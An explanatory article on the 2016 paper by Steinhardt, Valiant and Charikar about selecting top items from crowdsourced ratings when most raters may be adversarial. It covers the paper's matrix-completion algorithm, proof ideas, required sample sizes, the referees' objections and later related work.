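# Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar on learning from adversarial crowds

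## What problem does the paper set out to solve?

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* is a 2016 paper in theoretical machine learning by Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Moses Charikar, all then at Stanford University. They presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference then called NIPS. The paper is about crowdsourcing, which means splitting a large job into small pieces and giving them to many people whom the organiser does not know. People label images, translate text and review products this way, and students in large online courses grade one another's homework.

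Crowdsourced answers are often unreliable. Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, point out that the work is tedious and the pay low, so even workers who make an effort often get things wrong, while some "spammers" submit arbitrary answers to collect the fee. Most organisers give each task to several people and take the majority view or the average. This works reasonably well when errors are random, but poorly when raters want a particular wrong answer, as when a firm posts glowing reviews of its own products and hostile reviews of its rivals', or students agree to inflate one another's grades.

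Steinhardt and colleagues ask whether someone can find the good items from a crowd's ratings when most of the raters may be unreliable. In their model there are n raters (the paper also says "workers") and m items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. Each rater scores only a few items, chosen at random. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, but nobody knows which ones, and α may be well below one half. The rest may do anything. A trusted person, here called the curator (the paper says "manager", or just "we"), wants the top fraction β of the items, say the best tenth, and is willing to score a few items personally. An item's quality is the score the curator would give it on average.

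The main result is that, if a fixed fraction of the raters is reliable and there are about as many raters as items, the curator can check a small random sample and select items almost as good as the true best. The amount of work per person does not grow with the size of the collection. The average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the true top fraction, where ε is a tolerance the curator chooses in advance. The curator may therefore miss some of the best items, provided that the replacements are nearly as good.

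### Why averaging is not enough

Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate the setting with a table of six items scored by five raters. Two raters are good, one answers at random, and two are adversaries who give identical scores. The curator wants the top three items. In practice, most of the table would be empty because each rater sees only a few items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
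|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | .8 | .6 | .4 | .2 | .1 |
| First good rater | .9 | .8 | .7 | .6 | .5 | .4 |
| Second good rater | 1 | .9 | .8 | .2 | .1 | 0 |
| Random rater | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Each adversary | 1 | .8 | .6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, two adversaries | .98 | .66 | .74 | .16 | .32 | .48 |
| Average, six adversaries | .99 | .72 | .68 | .09 | .18 | .71 |

The last two rows are simple arithmetic on the paper's numbers, and the six-adversary case is not in the paper. With two adversaries, the average still selects the right three items but swaps the second and third. With six, the worst item averages about .71 and displaces the third best, which averages about .68. (Five adversaries would narrowly fail to do this.) The average true quality of the selection drops from .80 to about .63. The median does worse than the mean, because six of the nine raters agree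 on every item, so the median matches their scores and the worst item ties for first.

The adversaries give the three best items exactly their true quality, which neither good rater does, and rate the rest dishonestly. If they were tested only on items 1 to 3, they would seem to be the best raters in the crowd. Earlier work on clustering had studied "semirandom" models, in which an adversary may interfere with the data only in limited ways. Steinhardt and colleagues reject those models because they exclude strategies like this one, where adversaries rate some items accurately to gain credibility.

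### What makes a rater reliable

A reliable rater's errors must be independent, so the score they give an item cannot depend on any earlier scores. Unreliable raters, however, can study all the earlier ratings and coordinate their own.

A reliable rater must also agree with the curator, roughly, about which items are better. Steinhardt and colleagues call this property monotonicity. Write q(j) for the true quality of item j, and s(j) for the score that the rater gives it on average. The reliable raters are (L, ε₀)-monotonic if, for each of them and for every pair of items j and j′ with q(j) at least as large as q(j′),

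q(j) − q(j′) ≤ L · (s(j) − s(j′)) + ε₀.

If the curator thinks one item is much better than another, the rater must also give it a higher score on average. A larger constant L allows a smaller gap between the two average scores. The allowance ε₀ permits the rater to confuse items of nearly equal quality.

The paper illustrates L with items that are either good (1) or bad (0) and a rater who gives the right answer three times in five. A good item gets an average score of 3/5, and a bad item 2/5. The true gap is 1 and the gap in scores is 1/5, so the inequality holds with L = 5 and ε₀ = 0. More generally, a rater who is right with probability p has L = 1/(2p − 1), which is 1.25 when p = 0.9 and 50 when p = 0.51, and no finite L works for a rater who guesses at random (p = 0.5).

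A rater's harshness or leniency hardly matters under this definition, because taking a fixed amount off every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. In the table, the first good rater's scores all fall between .4 and .9, while the second's have a large gap between the third item and the fourth. If their scores are read as averages, both raters satisfy the inequality with L = 2 and ε₀ = 0. They also pick the same top three. For the adversaries, L = 2 would require an ε₀ of 2.3, on a scale where quality runs only from 0 to 1. Different standards do no harm because the curator asks for a top fraction of the items, not for their scores.

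Steinhardt and colleagues consider monotonicity a mild condition, and suggest that raters who violate it hardly deserve to be called reliable. It is less mild in one respect, because the inequality has to hold for every pair of items and a single deceptive item can violate it. If honest raters are accurate about everything else but give an item of quality .1 an average score of .9, comparing it with an item of quality .8 already forces ε₀ to be at least .7. Independence of errors does not help, since the honest raters are all wrong in the same direction.

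The model does not require a majority of the raters to be reliable. The dishonest raters do not have to follow any statistical pattern, and they may collude and know exactly how the honest raters behave. The honest raters can apply different standards, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same way.

### Why the curator has to rate something

The curator cannot skip the checking and rely on the crowd alone when α is below one half. Steinhardt and colleagues give a short argument for this.

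Suppose that 40% of the raters are honest and that an adversary controls another 40%. The adversary shuffles the items at random and has each dishonest rater score every item as an honest rater would score the item that took its place. The crowd then contains two groups of equal size, with the same mix of harsh and lenient members, the same sort of random error and the same degree of internal agreement. One group might favour items 1, 2 and 3, while the other favours items 2, 5 and 6. The data would look the same if the two groups swapped roles. More raters or more ratings from each would not help, because the extra data would have the same symmetry. A few scores from the curator do help, since they will tend to fit one group and not the other. Even a few can help a lot, because if a fraction α of the raters are honest, at most 1/α separate groups of that size fit into the crowd, and the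 curator has only a short list of candidates to tell apart.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) relies on the curator to score some items, which looks rather like using a gold set. A gold set is a collection of questions with known answers, which organisers mix in with the real work to test their workers. The paper's introduction argues against gold sets because they do not suit open-ended tasks, such as drawing an interesting picture, and may fail when raters collude. NIPS has published the six referees' reports, and three of the referees asked how this argument fits with the use of the curator's scores. One wondered whether the curator's judgments were just a gold set with some noise added.

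In the June 2016 preprint, Steinhardt and colleagues wrote that they assumed no gold set "or other cheap way to judge worker performance", and relied on a few judgments of their own made afterwards. In the final version, they more carefully deny only that there is a gold set *presented to each user*, which an adversary could identify and exploit. The curator checks randomly selected items after the raters have submitted their scores, and never shows them the checks as test questions. This concedes part of the objection, because the method does need some trustworthy answers. But because the items are chosen late and at random, dishonest raters cannot behave well on those items alone, and in the mathematics the curator's scores stay independent of anything the adversaries did. The adversaries in the table would pass a test that they knew to consist of items 1 to 3, but they could not count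 on passing a random one.

The referee who compared the checks to a noisy gold set also had trouble thinking of a use for the method, arguing that ratings on Yelp and Amazon are matters of taste, that crowds of paid labellers contain many spammers but few adversaries, and that penalties for cheating may deter most dishonest grading in a classroom. The point about taste is less damaging than it sounds, because the theorem guarantees items that the curator would rate highly, and raters with other tastes count as unreliable. The method therefore suits a person looking for something to read better than a shop whose customers disagree with one another.

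### Earlier work on unreliable crowds

The paper's subtitle is *Adversarial Crowdsourcing and Peer Prediction*. Peer prediction is a way of paying people to be honest when nobody can check their answers. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser named the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). In one of their examples, half of all products are good, and a good product pleases 85% of its buyers while a bad one pleases 45%. A buyer who has a bad experience should still expect the next buyer to have a good one, with probability 54%. A site that paid raters for agreeing with each other would therefore tempt this buyer to lie. Miller and colleagues instead use the buyer's report to forecast what another rater will say, and pay the buyer according to how accurate the forecast is. Under one standard scoring rule, the unhappy buyer expects a score of −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.75 for lying.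 Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by lying if the others tell the truth.

All of this depends on raters who want the payment. Someone who earns more from a false review than the scheme pays will write the false review. Steinhardt and colleagues drop the assumption that raters are rational and seek rewards, but they also drop the payments and add a curator who inspects some of the items. In peer prediction the manager cannot examine any of the tasks, so one referee doubted that the paper had much to do with it and asked for an explicit explanation or the removal of the phrase from the title. The phrase stayed in the title, and the final text describes peer prediction broadly, as obtaining truthful information by exploiting agreement between raters. The paper fits that description, but the referee's objection is reasonable under the narrower and more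 usual definition. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, still define these mechanisms by the incentives they create for truthful reporting without any verification.

Other researchers had used statistics instead of incentives. In the model of Karger and colleagues, each worker answers yes-or-no questions correctly with some fixed probability, the same for every question. In their "spammer-hammer" example, a worker is either always right or flips a coin. They show that inferring each worker's reliability from the pattern of agreement works much better than majority voting. They must assume that workers are right more than half the time on average, because otherwise the whole crowd could be consistently wrong and no one could tell. A fixed error rate also makes liars harmless. Once an algorithm has identified a worker who is always wrong, it can reverse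 that worker's answers and learn as much as from an honest one. This doesn't work on the adversaries in the table, who mix truth with lies.

Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, came closer to the adversarial setting. They wanted to detect abusive posts from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Their method narrows the quality of the posts to two exactly opposite verdicts that fit the votes equally well. To choose between them, it needs the identity of one user who is right more than half the time. Steinhardt and colleagues use the curator's checks for the same purpose. They learned of the earlier work from a referee and cited it in their final version, describing it as tolerating a number of arbitrary adversaries that is a vanishing share of the crowd. Ghosh and colleagues write of tolerating "a small constant fraction", but with an added error that grows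 with the number of adversaries. The two descriptions are compatible, because this error disappears only if the adversaries' share does. Under either description, the method could not handle a dishonest majority.

Steinhardt and colleagues describe the work of Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, as the closest to their own. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014), Christiano considered a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Under his protocol, honest members do nearly as well as if they had excluded every dishonest member from the start, even when the dishonest are a large majority. For a given share of honest members, the loss to each of them does not depend on the size of the community. In *Robust Collaborative Online Learning* (2016), he pursued the same aim for users who take turns choosing which expert's advice to follow and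 then report how it turned out. If the users simply pool their reports, dishonest ones can do damage proportional to T, the number of rounds. Christiano's algorithm limits the damage to the order of √T.

These guarantees hold for every possible group of honest users at once, so Christiano's algorithms never have to decide who is honest and don't need a curator. They can work without one because users keep finding out how good their choices were, whereas the raters in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* submit their scores and learn nothing further. Christiano's algorithms can also give different recommendations to groups whose tastes conflict, while the curator needs a single list of the best items.

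## How can reliable ratings be found when most raters may be lying?

Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so Steinhardt and colleagues first consider sorting the crowd into clusters with similar opinions. The reliable raters would form a single cluster of at least αn people. At most 1/α clusters could be that large, and the curator could test each of them on a few random items.

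Dishonest raters can then either rate much as the honest ones do, which does little harm, or push hard for other items, which puts them in a different cluster. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) give this explanation for a much wider class of problems and call the crowdsourcing paper an early version of that work.

Reliable ratings are hard to find because each rater scores so few items. Suppose there are 40,000 raters and 40,000 items, and each rater scores 20. Only about one pair of raters in a hundred will have an item in common (20 × 20 / 40,000), and we can learn little from a single shared item. Comparing raters two at a time therefore won't work. The full table of scores contains more information, because each rater shares an item with about 400 others, who share items with others in turn.

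Steinhardt and colleagues treat the task as matrix completion, which means filling in a mostly empty table from a few known entries. The full table, M, would have a row for each rater and a column for each item, with a 1 for each item in that rater's top βm and a 0 for every other item. The reliable raters' rows would be nearly identical, and the algorithm uses this similarity to fill in the items they did not score.

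### Collecting the ratings

The curator first assigns items to raters at random. Each rater receives each item with probability k/m, or about k items per rater. If a rater has more than 2k items, the curator removes the excess, and then does the same for any item with more than 2k raters. The raters submit their scores only after this.

The caps prevent a problem that arises in large, sparse tables. Le, Levina and Vershynin (2015), in *Concentration and regularization of random graphs*, studied random networks in which each point has only a few links on average. By chance, some points in a large network have far more links than that, and even one such point can dominate the measure of noise on which the proof of the crowdsourcing theorem depends. The problem gets worse as the network grows. Le and colleagues proved that it disappears if one removes enough links from the most connected points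 to bring them down to twice the expected number, and that any choice of links to remove works. The caps would affect few raters, since the chance that a given rater exceeds them is at most e^(−k/3), or about 0.1% when k is 20.

Random assignment also prevents raters from choosing what they rate. On a review site, a firm can send all its fake reviewers to its own product. With random assignment, an adversary who controls 30,000 of the 40,000 accounts would supply only about three quarters of the scores for any one item.

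### Filling in the table

Write Ã for the table of observed scores, with zeros in the empty cells. The algorithm multiplies each entry of Ã by the matching entry of M, adds up the results, and chooses M to make this total as large as possible. M must satisfy three conditions:

- every entry lies between 0 and 1;
- each row adds up to at most βm;
- the nuclear norm of M is at most (2/(αε)) · √(αβnm).

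A fractional entry means that an item is partly on a rater's list. Allowing fractions makes the optimisation problem convex, so computers can solve it efficiently. One of the paper's referees asked how the method distinguishes a score of zero from an empty cell, but it does not need to, because neither adds to the total.

Without the condition on the nuclear norm, the rows would have nothing to do with one another. The algorithm would put a 1 on every item that a rater had scored above zero and could fill the rest of the row arbitrarily. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix follows each of its independent patterns. It is low when many rows follow the same few patterns. (Limiting the number of patterns directly would make the problem much harder to solve, so the nuclear norm is a common substitute.)

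If four raters all select the same 10,000 items, the nuclear norm of their rows is √(4 × 10,000) = 200. If they select four lists of 10,000 items with no overlap, each row contributes √10,000 = 100 and the norm is 400. Agreement therefore uses up less of the limit on the norm, and the difference grows with the number of raters. When a rater's own scores leave most of a row undetermined, the algorithm can keep the norm lower by filling in the rest to match other raters whose scores are compatible.

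The curator has to supply α and ε in advance, and another referee complained that this limits the method's usefulness. The complaint is fair, although α only has to be a lower bound on the share of reliable raters. Underestimating α is safe, but it loosens the norm limit and so requires more ratings.

### Two attacks that explain the limits

The limit on M's nuclear norm has to be well above √(αβnm), the nuclear norm of a single group of αn raters who all select the same βm items. In an appendix, Steinhardt and colleagues describe an attack that shows why. The adversaries divide into groups as large as the honest one, and each group gives a score of 1 to its own block of items and 1 − ε to everything else. Only the curator's scores can distinguish the honest group from the others, so M has to keep every group's list until those scores are used.

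Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that α and β are both 1/4, n and m are both 40,000, and ε is 0.1. There are four groups of 10,000 raters, and each group favours a different 10,000 items. Each group's block has a nuclear norm of 10,000, and the four together have a norm of 40,000. If the limit were only 10,000, the algorithm could do no better than write 1/4 in every cell, which would give the curator no basis for choosing between items. The limit must be at least 40,000 for each group to have its own list. Here the groups score the other blocks 0.9, so even the wrong list is only ε worse than the right one, a loss the curator has agreed to tolerate. If they scored those blocks 0 instead, the norms would be the same but the wrong list would be worthless.

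The algorithm's limit on the nuclear norm in this example is 800,000, twenty times what the four blocks need. This still excludes completely random ratings, since the norm would be about 2.9 million if all 40,000 raters selected their items at random. The extra factor of twenty is 2/ε. Steinhardt and colleagues used it to limit the adversaries' influence, but do not know whether it is necessary or their analysis is loose. The other two conditions already keep the norm below √n · √(βnm), so with these values of α and ε the limit has no effect unless there are more than 1,600 raters.

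The limit on each row prevents a different attack. If the algorithm instead looked for every item that a rater scored above 1/2, spammers could gain influence by praising a random half of the items. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate this with ten raters and twelve items, of which two are good. Four honest raters praise only the two good items. The other six form three pairs, and each pair praises six random items. Without the row limit, each selected cell with a score of 1 adds 1/2 to the total, because the algorithm subtracts the threshold. With the row limit, there is no threshold and the cell adds 1. The table compares how much each group adds to the total with how much norm it uses. The paper does not include this arithmetic either.

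| | Added to total | Nuclear norm | Added per unit of norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No row limit: four honest raters, 2 items each | 4 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| No row limit: two spammers, 6 items each | 6 | 3.46 | 1.73 |
| Row limit of 2: four honest raters, 2 items each | 8 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Row limit of 2: two spammers, 2 items each | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Without the row limit, a pair of spammers adds more to the total per unit of norm than four honest raters who agree, so the algorithm would make room for all the spammers first. The same is true in a crowd of any size. In units of √(αβnm), a group of spammers adds about 0.61 to the total per unit of norm, and the honest group adds 0.50. To make room for everyone, the curator would have to raise the norm limit by a further factor of about 1/β. With the row limit, praising more items no longer helps, and the larger group adds more per unit of norm.

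### Choosing one list

M now contains a list for every rater, and the curator needs only one. To choose it, the curator scores about k₀ random items. The algorithm then picks 2·log(2/δ)/α rows of M at random, where δ is the chance of failure that the curator will accept. If α is 1/2 and δ is 0.01, that is 22 rows. For each row, the algorithm adds up the curator's scores for the items on the list, weighting each score by the item's entry in the row, and keeps the row with the highest sum.

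Drawing 22 rows is enough because acceptable rows are common. When α is 1/2, a random row has at least an even chance of belonging to a reliable rater. At least half of the reliable raters have rows that fall short of the ideal by at most twice the average shortfall among reliable raters. Each draw therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of finding an acceptable row, and the chance that all 22 draws fail is less than 1 in 500.

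The winning row may belong to a dishonest rater, but this does no harm because the curator only needs a good list. The curator's checks are random and come last, so a liar's list that does best on a large enough sample is probably good on the other items too. In the June 2016 preprint, Steinhardt and colleagues used a different rule that scores every row and averages the αn best.

The chosen row may still contain fractions, so the algorithm must convert it into a set of items. For example, a row for six items might have entries 1, .8, .7, .3, .2 and 0, and the curator might want three items. The algorithm treats the entries as lengths and lays them end to end on a line of length 3. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and selects the items that lie at u, u + 1 and u + 2. This gives items 1, 2 and 3 half of the time, items 1, 2 and 4 with probability 30%, and items 1, 3 and 5 with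 probability 20%. Each item's chance of selection equals its entry in the row, and no draw can select more than three items. Because some draws will be unlucky, the algorithm checks each set against the scores the curator has already given, and draws again if the set does noticeably worse than the fractional row.

### Why the adversaries can do only limited damage

To prove that this works, Steinhardt and colleagues compare M with an ideal table in which every honest rater's row lists exactly the items the curator would rank highest.

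Some of the error comes from chance, since honest raters make mistakes and each sees only a random handful of items. The paper's Lemma 1 shows that this noise averages out. Replacing every honest score with its expected value, while leaving the adversaries' scores alone, changes the total for any permitted table by at most the table's nuclear norm multiplied by a measure of the noise. Because of the caps, this measure grows only like √k, while the honest raters' contribution to the total grows like k. With enough ratings per person, the table the algorithm finds does almost as well on the noise-free scores as the ideal table.

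*Community detection in sparse networks via Grothendieck's inequality* (Guédon and Vershynin, 2014) uses a similar argument to find communities in networks. It needs no caps because it measures the noise in a way that is insensitive to members with unusually many connections. The argument nearly completes the proof in that setting, because every member of the network has a true place in it, so a table whose total is almost the best possible must be close to the true one. But a liar's row has no true version, so a table might reach an excellent total by fitting the liars' ratings at the expense of the honest raters'.

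Lemma 2 limits how much adversaries can affect the honest raters' rows of M, and Steinhardt and colleagues regard it as the most novel part of their argument. It relies on two of the three conditions on M applying to each row separately. An adversary's scores don't affect whether an honest rater's entries lie between 0 and 1, or how long that rater's list may be. The rows share only the limit on the nuclear norm, so adversaries can affect the honest rows only by submitting scores that lead the algorithm to use more of the allowed norm on the adversaries' rows.

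The proof measures this influence with a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces the fixed limit on nuclear norm with a penalty subtracted from the objective. The multiplier is the penalty per unit of norm, set just high enough that the best table stays within the limit. If it is small, extra norm would raise the objective only slightly, so the algorithm has little to gain by taking norm from the honest raters.

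The penalty per unit is low because the limit is high. Scores cannot exceed 1 and each list has a limited length, so apart from noise, no table can have a total above βkn. Steinhardt and colleagues show that at a rate of εk√(αβn/m) per unit, any table above the limit would incur a penalty greater than its total, so the actual rate cannot be higher than this.

In the example with 40,000 raters, the penalty is at most 0.025k per unit of nuclear norm. The honest raters' block has a nuclear norm of 10,000, so its penalty is at most 250k. The block can contribute up to 2,500k, since each of the 10,000 honest raters scores about k items and a quarter of those are among the best. The penalty is thus at most a tenth of that maximum, which matches the tolerance ε of a tenth. This is why the proof needs the factor of 2/ε in the nuclear norm limit. A tighter limit would raise the penalty per unit and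 give the adversaries more influence, while a looser one would let in more noise and require more ratings to offset it.

Even so, small distortions in 10,000 honest rows might add up. These rows are identical in the ideal table, so the proof can treat the distortion as the same in all of them. Without that step, the bound on the damage could be weaker by a factor of up to 100, the square root of 10,000.

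Steinhardt and colleagues show that the lists in the honest rows fall short of the ideal by at most (1 + √2)ε on average, or about 2.4ε. Of this bound, ε comes from noise and √2ε from the adversaries. A curator who wants an average shortfall of at most 0.1 at this stage can run the algorithm with ε set to about 0.041. The paper removes the factor of 1 + √2 from its theorems in the same way, by using a smaller ε.

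This shortfall is measured in the honest raters' average scores. By monotonicity, the corresponding shortfall in true quality is at most Lε + ε₀. Choosing a single row can double that, and the curator's small sample adds another ε, so the final version's bound is (2L + 1)ε + 2ε₀. The preprint's averaging rule avoids the doubling and gives (L + 1)ε + ε₀. If the reliable raters' average scores match the curator's exactly, L is 1 and ε₀ is 0, so the final version's bound is 3ε. For raters who are right only three times in five, L is 5 and the bound rises to 11ε.

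## How many ratings does the guarantee require, and have later results lowered the number?

Theorem 2, the paper's full result, covers any collection with at least as many items as raters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Steinhardt and colleagues proved that it is enough for each rater to score

k ≈ (m/n) / (βα³ε⁴)

items and for the curator to score

k₀ ≈ 1 / (βε²).

The average shortfall in quality is then within the bound given earlier, (2L + 1)ε + 2ε₀. Theorem 1 is the special case with equal numbers of raters and items, in which the reliable raters' average scores match the curator's. (The abstract in the conference's online record has α where the theorem has α³, which is a misprint.)

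When there are as many items as raters (m = n), neither count depends on the size of the collection. With ten times as many items as raters, each rater has ten times the work. Some increase is unavoidable because someone has to rate every item. Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the raters' work by 16 and the curator's by 4. Halving the reliable fraction α multiplies the raters' work by 8 and barely affects the curator's.

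### What the formulas give in practice

The paper gives no worked examples of how many ratings are needed, so the figures below are calculated from its two formulas, without the constants and logarithms. They assume that half of the raters are reliable, the curator wants the best tenth of the items, there are as many raters as items, and ε₀ is 0.

| Reliable raters | ε | Guaranteed shortfall | Items per rater | Items for the curator |
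|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the curator on average (L = 1) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| Match the curator on average (L = 1) | 0.033 | 0.1 | 65 million | 9,000 |
| Right three times in five (L = 5) | 0.1 | none | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| Right three times in five (L = 5) | 0.009 | 0.1 | 11.7 billion | 121,000 |

The workload is manageable for the curator but not for the raters. Even in the first row, with a million raters and a million items, each rater would have to score four-fifths of the items. With fewer than 800,000 items, the formula gives more ratings per person than there are items, so the raters might as well score everything. The curator could then compare them directly without filling in a table.

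The guarantee requires far more ratings when raters are less accurate. With L at 5 and ε at 0.1, the bound on the shortfall is 1.1, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. To lower that bound to 0.1, the curator has to set ε near 0.009, which multiplies the raters' work by about 14,600 and the curator's by 121.

All of these numbers are sufficient for the proof, but the algorithm may need far fewer ratings in practice. The full bound is even larger because it includes a factor of log³(2/δ), which is about 150 if the curator accepts a 1% chance of failure.

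### Where the fourth power comes from

The number of ratings required from the raters comes from Lemma 1, which bounds the random error in the honest scores. The αn honest raters score about k items each, and a share β of those items belong on the ideal list, so honest raters can add at most about αβkn to the total that the algorithm maximises. The proof allows random error to change that total by at most εαβkn/2.

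Steinhardt and colleagues bound the noise by C√k, for some constant C, times the limit on the table's nuclear norm. The proof therefore needs

C√k · (2/(αε)) · √(αβnm) ≤ ½ · ε · αβkn.

Solving for k gives

k ≥ 16C² · (m/n) / (βα³ε⁴).

The right side has a factor of ε because the curator wants an accurate answer, and the left side has a factor of 1/ε from the norm limit's extra 2/ε. Moving both to one side gives ε². Because k appears under a square root, solving for k squares this to ε⁴.

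The factor of 2/ε may not be necessary. If a better proof could remove it, the same calculation would give k of order 1/(βα³ε²), which is 8,000 in the table's first row instead of 800,000. If the proof could also remove the factor of 1/α in the norm limit, k would be of order 1/(αβε²), or 2,000 in that row.

The final version of the paper suggests that a tight result might look like this last figure, 1/(αβε²). The suggestion rests on a loose analogy with the stochastic block model, a standard model of random networks with hidden groups, where researchers have conjectured how many links an efficient algorithm needs to find the groups. The preprint suggested a lower figure, with the smaller of α and β in place of their product. But the attack with 1/α equally plausible groups rules out just dropping the 1/α from the norm limit. Reaching 1/(αβε²) would take a finer analysis of the noise or a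 different algorithm.

### The curator's share is close to the minimum

Steinhardt and colleagues state that when α is no larger than β, any successful method requires the curator to evaluate at least on the order of 1/(βε²) items. The number of curator evaluations in their theorem is therefore within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

They do not write out the proof, but describe it as a reduction to estimating noisy coin flips. The idea is roughly that when α is at most β, there can be enough groups of raters to put forward 1/β separate lists that cover the whole collection. If one list is better than the rest by ε, the curator has to find it from noisy scores, which is like finding one slightly biased coin among 1/β coins. Each coin needs about 1/ε² flips.

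The bound does not cover the examples in the table, where α is 1/2 and β is 1/10. A crowd that is half honest can contain only about two large groups. A curator who first looked at the groups' lists and then checked items on which they disagree might need fewer checks than one who sampled at random.

### The referees' practical objections

One referee of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues wrote that the number of ratings per worker seemed impractical even if α, β and ε were all 1/2. The formula then gives 256 ratings per worker, for a tolerance of half the quality scale. Another referee singled out the growth with 1/ε⁴. Two referees wanted the method tested on real data, and one of them called this necessary to confirm that the assumptions hold. The published paper has no experiments, so it offers no evidence on how far the true requirement lies below the proven one.

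Two referees also questioned whether it is surprising that the work per rater stays constant. One pointed out that the theorem tolerates a constant amount of error and assumes a constant fraction of good workers, and that the guarantee fails if the permitted chance of error must shrink as the collection grows. The referee is right, because the work can stay constant only if the curator is allowed to misjudge a few items. If each item receives 20 ratings on average and half the raters are honest, about one item in 22,000 will get no honest rating. A million items would include about 45 of these, and nobody could place them reliably.

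Even with this objection, the result is not routine. Earlier work on sparse networks also needed only a constant number of links per member, but it could withstand only a vanishing share of adversaries, not a dishonest majority. Steinhardt and colleagues did tone down their language. They wrote in the preprint that the work "amazingly" does not grow with n, and changed the word to "interestingly" in the final version.

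The paper ends with three questions about the raters' workload: whether the dependence on α, β and ε can be improved, whether each rater can do much less if there are many more raters than items, and whether it would help to choose questions based on earlier answers. Later papers are relevant to all three, but most of them change the problem.

### A general theory of untrusted data

Charikar and colleagues extended the approach from ratings to a large class of statistical problems and named two versions of the task. In list-decodable learning, only a fraction α of the data is genuine, and the algorithm returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. In semi-verified learning, the algorithm also gets a small set of trusted data and must return a single answer.

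A method that returns a list of possible answers can be turned into one that uses trusted data, and vice versa. About log(s) trusted points are enough to pick the right answer from a list of s. If a method needs t trusted points, one can instead run it on sets of t points drawn from the untrusted data and list the results. After about (1/α)^t draws, one of the sets probably contains only genuine points. The crowdsourcing algorithm fits this scheme, with the rows of the completed table as the list and the curator's scores as the trusted data.

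Their main example is estimating an average in many dimensions. Suppose each point has 10,000 coordinates and a tenth of the points are genuine, with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. A single genuine point typically lies about 100σ from the true average. The algorithm returns a list of about ten candidates, one of which lies within about 5.5σ of the true average, again ignoring constant factors.

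Charikar and colleagues' closest result to crowdsourcing is about networks where members of a hidden group link to one another more often than to outsiders, while corrupted members link however they like. Their method can approximately find the groups if each member has on the order of 1/α³ links, where α is the share of the smallest group. The 2016 theorem has the same power of α, while the best efficient methods for uncorrupted networks needed about 1/α².

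The dependence on accuracy looks better, but the two problems are not directly comparable. If members link to their own group twice as often as to others, the bound implies that the required number of links grows only as 1/ε, where ε is the share of a group that the algorithm may misplace. This relies on a fixed, large difference between the two rates of linking, whereas good and bad items in the ratings problem may differ by very little.

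### Many more raters than items

With enough raters, each of them can do very little. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, considered n items with yes-or-no answers and raters who each evaluate r random items. A fraction α of the raters are good and get each answer wrong independently with probability p. The others may do anything. Given the true answers to a constant number of random items, the algorithm recovers all but a share ε of the answers, provided that

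α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

If good raters make no mistakes, rating four items each is enough for any α above 1/16, and rating ten each is enough for any α above 1/1,024. If good raters are right only three times in five, rating four items each is just enough when half the crowd is good.

For every set of r items, the algorithm counts how often each of the 2^r possible combinations of answers occurs. The condition on α ensures that good raters alone make the true combination more common than 1 in 2^r, so the algorithm can rule out every combination at or below that frequency. It always rules out at least one, because the average frequency is 1 in 2^r and the combinations cannot all be above average.

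The case r = 2 shows how this leads to answers. In any pair of items, at least one combination of answers is impossible, so one of the first item's two possible answers would determine the second item's answer. When an item is paired with each of the others, one of its two answers must therefore determine the answers to at least half of them. The algorithm guesses that every item has the opposite, less informative answer, and checks this guess against a random sample of true answers. If they all agree, the guess is right for nearly every item. If one disagrees, that item has its more informative answer, which determines the answers to at least half of the rest. Either way, the algorithm makes large progress from a constant number of checks and can repeat them on the remaining items.

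The condition cannot be weakened, because if α is exactly 1/(2 − 2p)^r, the dishonest raters can make all combinations equally common, so the ratings contain no information. Meister and Valiant also argue that matrix methods are unlikely to reach this limit. When each rater scores r items, a table built from only r patterns can fit all the ratings perfectly, so such methods can probably distinguish at most about r groups of raters, not 2^r.

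The guarantee requires on the order of n^r raters for n items. For 10,000 items and r = 4, that is 10¹⁶ people, over a million times the world's population. For r = 2, which is enough if more than a quarter of the raters are good and make no mistakes, it is 100 million, which a very large website might have. If the algorithm can look up any set of ratings instantly, its running time grows only in proportion to the number of items, but it grows very fast with r. The algorithm makes about 2^(2r)/ε checks, or 2,560 for r = 4 and ε = 0.1. A slower method needs only about r·log(1/ε)/ε checks, which is under 100 for the same values.

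This answers the question about large crowds, at least for yes-or-no items. It also partly addresses the complaint that the curator has to know α. The algorithm does not take α as an input, but the number of raters required still depends on it.

### Choosing questions as the answers come in

Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, let the algorithm choose what to ask next. They have a different aim, which is to learn a rule that classifies new examples correctly, such as one for recognising spam. They assume that some rule in a known class is always right, and that a fraction α of the raters always answer according to it.

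Each rater then labels about 1/α examples, and a trusted expert labels at most 2/α. If 40% of the raters are perfect, one answer from the expert is enough. If a clear majority are perfect, each rater labels one example and the algorithm needs no expert.

These numbers are so low because the algorithm can dismiss a rater after one mistake. Perfect raters make up a share α of the crowd, so if more than a share 1 − α gives the same answer, at least one of them is perfect and the answer is correct. Otherwise the algorithm asks the expert and dismisses everyone who was wrong. This removes a sizeable part of the crowd but never a perfect rater, so perfect raters eventually become a majority.

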